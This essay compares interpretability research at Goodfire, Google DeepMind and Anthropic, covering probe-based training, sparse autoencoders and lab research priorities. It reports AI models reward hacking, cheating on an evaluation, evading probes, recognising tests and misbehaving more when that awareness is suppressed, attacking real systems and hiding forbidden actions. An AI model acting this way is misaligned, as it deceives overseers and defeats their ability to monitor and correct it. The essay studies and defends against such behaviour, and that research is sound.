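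Funding records and access agreements are good evidence of people's incentives and of what they are allowed to do. They can't show whether Goodfire has softened a finding to please OpenAI, or whether a lab team has softened one to please its managers. To establish that, someone would have to compare what the researchers found with what they published. OpenAI's board committee will be able to do this for Transluce, because it will have both the full findings and the public report.

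## What the published research shows

Outsiders can tell which problems each side chose, how it tackled them and what other researchers thought of the results, even without seeing the unpublished work.

### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath set out the plan for intentional design in February 2026, in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again, hoping their tests catch everything that matters. McGrath wants to see what a model would learn from each training example and keep only the wanted part.

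His illustration is a text that does basic maths in pirate-speak. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the gradient, the signal that training uses to work out how to change the model, and measures how strongly it bears on each feature of a sparse autoencoder. The score for feature i is

sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ aᵢ(t) [dᵢ · g(t)]

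Here T is the number of tokens in the text, aᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, dᵢ is the feature's direction in the activations, and g(t) is the gradient at that token. The product dᵢ · g(t) is large when the gradient lines up with the feature's direction. A large score for a pirate feature therefore suggests that the text would change the model's use of pirate-speak.

McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the gradient before it changes the weights fails, because the text still pushes the model towards pirate-speak and the model learns to represent it another way. His principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient). He says Goodfire has other ways of modifying training that models haven't learned to circumvent so far, but he doesn't describe them, and he says current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours.

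The safety argument is that models can learn things from training that nobody intended to teach them. McGrath cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. He hopes that a second language model, given a written set of principles, would monitor the first one's training and select what it should learn from each example.

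### Rewarding a model with its own activations

The first published test, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, was much more modest. McGrath and his co-authors used probes to reduce made-up facts in Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter open-weight model. Checking facts with web searches is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout a training run, so the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5, check a set of Gemma's claims that way. They then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations.

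One probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another judges whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma adds a correction or retraction to the answer. Two more probes grade these, and their grades are the reward in reinforcement learning. Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

On 999 prompts held back for testing, made-up facts fell by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Only part of the drop came from training. About 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims, 12.5 from fixing individual errors, and 35 from the effect of corrections on the rest of the answer, since a model that has just corrected a date is less likely to build on the wrong one. The untrained model got 24.9 points of this last effect just from having corrections inserted, so a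 company could get a good part of the benefit from monitoring alone. The best result also required the model to write up to 32 versions of a correction for the probes to choose from.

A model trained this way can learn to evade the probes by changing its activations instead of its answers, as critics fear. McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method fail like this.

Goodfire ran the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed text written by the model in training. The model in training could therefore increase its reward only by changing its text, not by changing its own activations directly. After training, the researchers ran the probes on the trained model and found that they worked equally well there.

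This is good evidence that the frozen copy prevented one kind of evasion in this experiment. But a model could still learn to phrase false claims in ways that the probes miss, and the probes could reproduce any consistent mistakes Gemini made. The result also comes from one mid-sized model and one behaviour, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point". Unlike a model that makes up a historical date, a model pursuing a hidden goal might gain something by concealing what it is doing.

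A negative result from robotics points to another way the method could fail. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used features from a sparse autoencoder to choose between possible movements for a simulated robot. The features correlated with success, but when the software found movements that scored much higher on them, the robot didn't succeed more often. The experiment involved no further training, so the robot's model could not have learned to evade anything. Goodfire's probes had an advantage here because the researchers trained them on labels for what they wanted to reduce.

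McGrath also proposes training with one set of techniques and testing with another, to keep interpretability useful as an independent check. The training tools must use few resources because they run constantly, while a developer could devote far more to a thorough examination before release. He concedes that the most successful tools all share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training broke that assumption, the testing tools might fail along with the training tools. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical.

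### Whether customers explain the direction

Made-up facts are a convenient first problem for a company because customers already complain about them. Goodfire's write-up of the experiment also includes an advertisement for Silico, its platform for designing models. Goodfire's scientific reason for choosing the problem is also sound, since factual claims are hard to check at scale but still have right answers.

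Demand is a weaker explanation for intentional design as a whole. Before McGrath's essay appeared, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on a very similar problem at MATS, supervised by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They wanted to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. Removing parts of the gradient didn't work for them either, but blocking the unwanted concepts in the activations during training did, and it prevented emergent misalignment in some cases. McGrath lists their method among his inspirations. Since researchers with no customers had reached the same question, he didn't need a buyer to find it interesting. Customers probably influenced which behaviour Goodfire tried first.

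Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) fits both explanations, because cheating agents are a serious safety problem and companies that run agents will pay to catch them. Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers, including McGrath, found an internal signal that accompanies the cheating and built probes to detect it in real time. The paper, published in September, cites the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Two months later, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would help monitor its training runs.

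Goodfire has also published work with no obvious buyer, including papers on how models memorise text and represent the course of a story. These papers are better evidence of research freedom than the hallucination experiment, though they show little about how much of their time the researchers spend on such work.

### The dispute over single neurons

Goodfire's most contested publication casts doubt on sparse autoencoders, the method behind its first product. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the evidence that made these autoencoders seem necessary. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, because concepts that rarely occur together seldom interfere.

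Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, the early image model behind much of this evidence. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, much like the example McGrath gave on The Cognitive Revolution in 2024. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the model's last layer, which Cammarata blames on the model's architecture and weak tools. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model uses later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He also says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

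Some researchers were delighted, and one called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news story that draws on MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

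Potts is a little harsh about the image model, because holding size and data constant makes the comparison fair. But "easy to interpret" depends on who is judging and how strict they are, and a result about one image model may not carry over to a language model that plans and writes code. Hilton's objection could hold even if every neuron had a clear label, because explaining a decision requires knowing both what activates each neuron and how thousands of them combine to produce it. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

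Goodfire deserves some credit for publishing an argument against sparse autoencoders, the technique it built Ember on. It had less to lose than it would have had in 2024, because it had already begun to move from autoencoders to the geometry of activations, as McGrath and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution in March. The essay also suits a company that sells interpretability, because its main point is that interpretability is easier than people feared.

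### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The lab teams have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks a safety goal, finds a measurable proxy task on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. In open-ended exploration, it aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

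The team attributed much of the change to its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between how accurately the autoencoders rebuild activations and how few features they use. Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tried to put the autoencoders to use. It had predicted that probes built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

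The post also lists obstacles that better autoencoders wouldn't remove. Models now reason in long chains and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace. They also self-repair, an effect McGrath measured in the Hydra experiments. The post lists superposition too, so if Cammarata were right, that obstacle would go but the other two would remain. The team now wants a stronger justification for studies of tiny models such as GPT-2 Small, the subject of McGrath's copy suppression paper.

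Its main example of useful work came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind noted that such experiments have to rule out side effects of the intervention, but the zero rate was clearly misleading. One pair of prompts was enough to find what to subtract, and autoencoders did no better. Outsiders couldn't have done this work before release without Anthropic's permission.

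DeepMind's team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro. It found some signs that the model recognised tests, and odd passages that resembled frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading". Reading transcripts requires no interpretability technique, but only people inside the company had access to these.

Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether the change was wise. One argued that demanding a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from important science, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both could be right about the field as a whole, since DeepMind's team still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several. A commenter who had doubted mechanistic interpretability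 for years thanked Nanda and said that most people change direction quietly.

### Why Anthropic's team followed

A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar shift, for somewhat different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the group had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

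A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents need to be explained, and the explanation often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

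Anthropic had already built a tool for such cases. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding and did not directly reward readable or true descriptions. Even so, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed the findings with other methods.

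### Evidence, pressure and what stays private

Both labs narrowed their aims. DeepMind's team seems to have done so because of evidence rather than a loss of research freedom, since it tested a prediction and published the failure. Goodfire also found that simpler probes often beat autoencoders, though it had strong commercial reasons to want autoencoders to work. A team guided by its employer's sales targets would probably have moved towards product features, but DeepMind's took as its model an audit that made a competitor's product look worse and could do the same to Gemini.

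Anthropic's case is less clear because its reasons are mostly about what safety work needs now, which is hard to separate from what the company needs. Investigating a model that attacked real systems is valuable research, but a company must also do it after an embarrassing incident, and Lindsey lists explaining the causes to the public as one reason for the shift. That gives the team a conflict of interest much like Goodfire's at OpenAI. Nothing in the post suggests that managers imposed the change, but a team leader writing on the company's research site would be unlikely to say so if they had.

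Goodfire has kept the more ambitious aims. McGrath eventually wants to specify complex behaviours and have training reliably produce them, and Cammarata thinks researchers can study whole networks directly. This is some evidence that researchers at the startup are freer to choose their questions. But one would also expect ambitious aims from a company whose investors need a very large success, so ambition alone doesn't show that the researchers are freer.

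Goodfire and the frontier labs both withhold some of their research. Goodfire describes the aims of intentional design at length but hasn't published some of its working methods. DeepMind discussed the Gemini transcripts only briefly in its safety report on the model. Anthropic released code and trained versions of its activation-describing tool for open models, so outsiders can check the method but can't repeat the audit of Claude.

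Anthropic published evidence that one of its own commercial models behaved worse when it didn't think it was being tested. Goodfire has published work that undercuts its own earlier methods, but its hallucination experiment used a free Google model and didn't reflect badly on any customer. The labs have the better example so far of freedom to publish unwelcome findings about a product.
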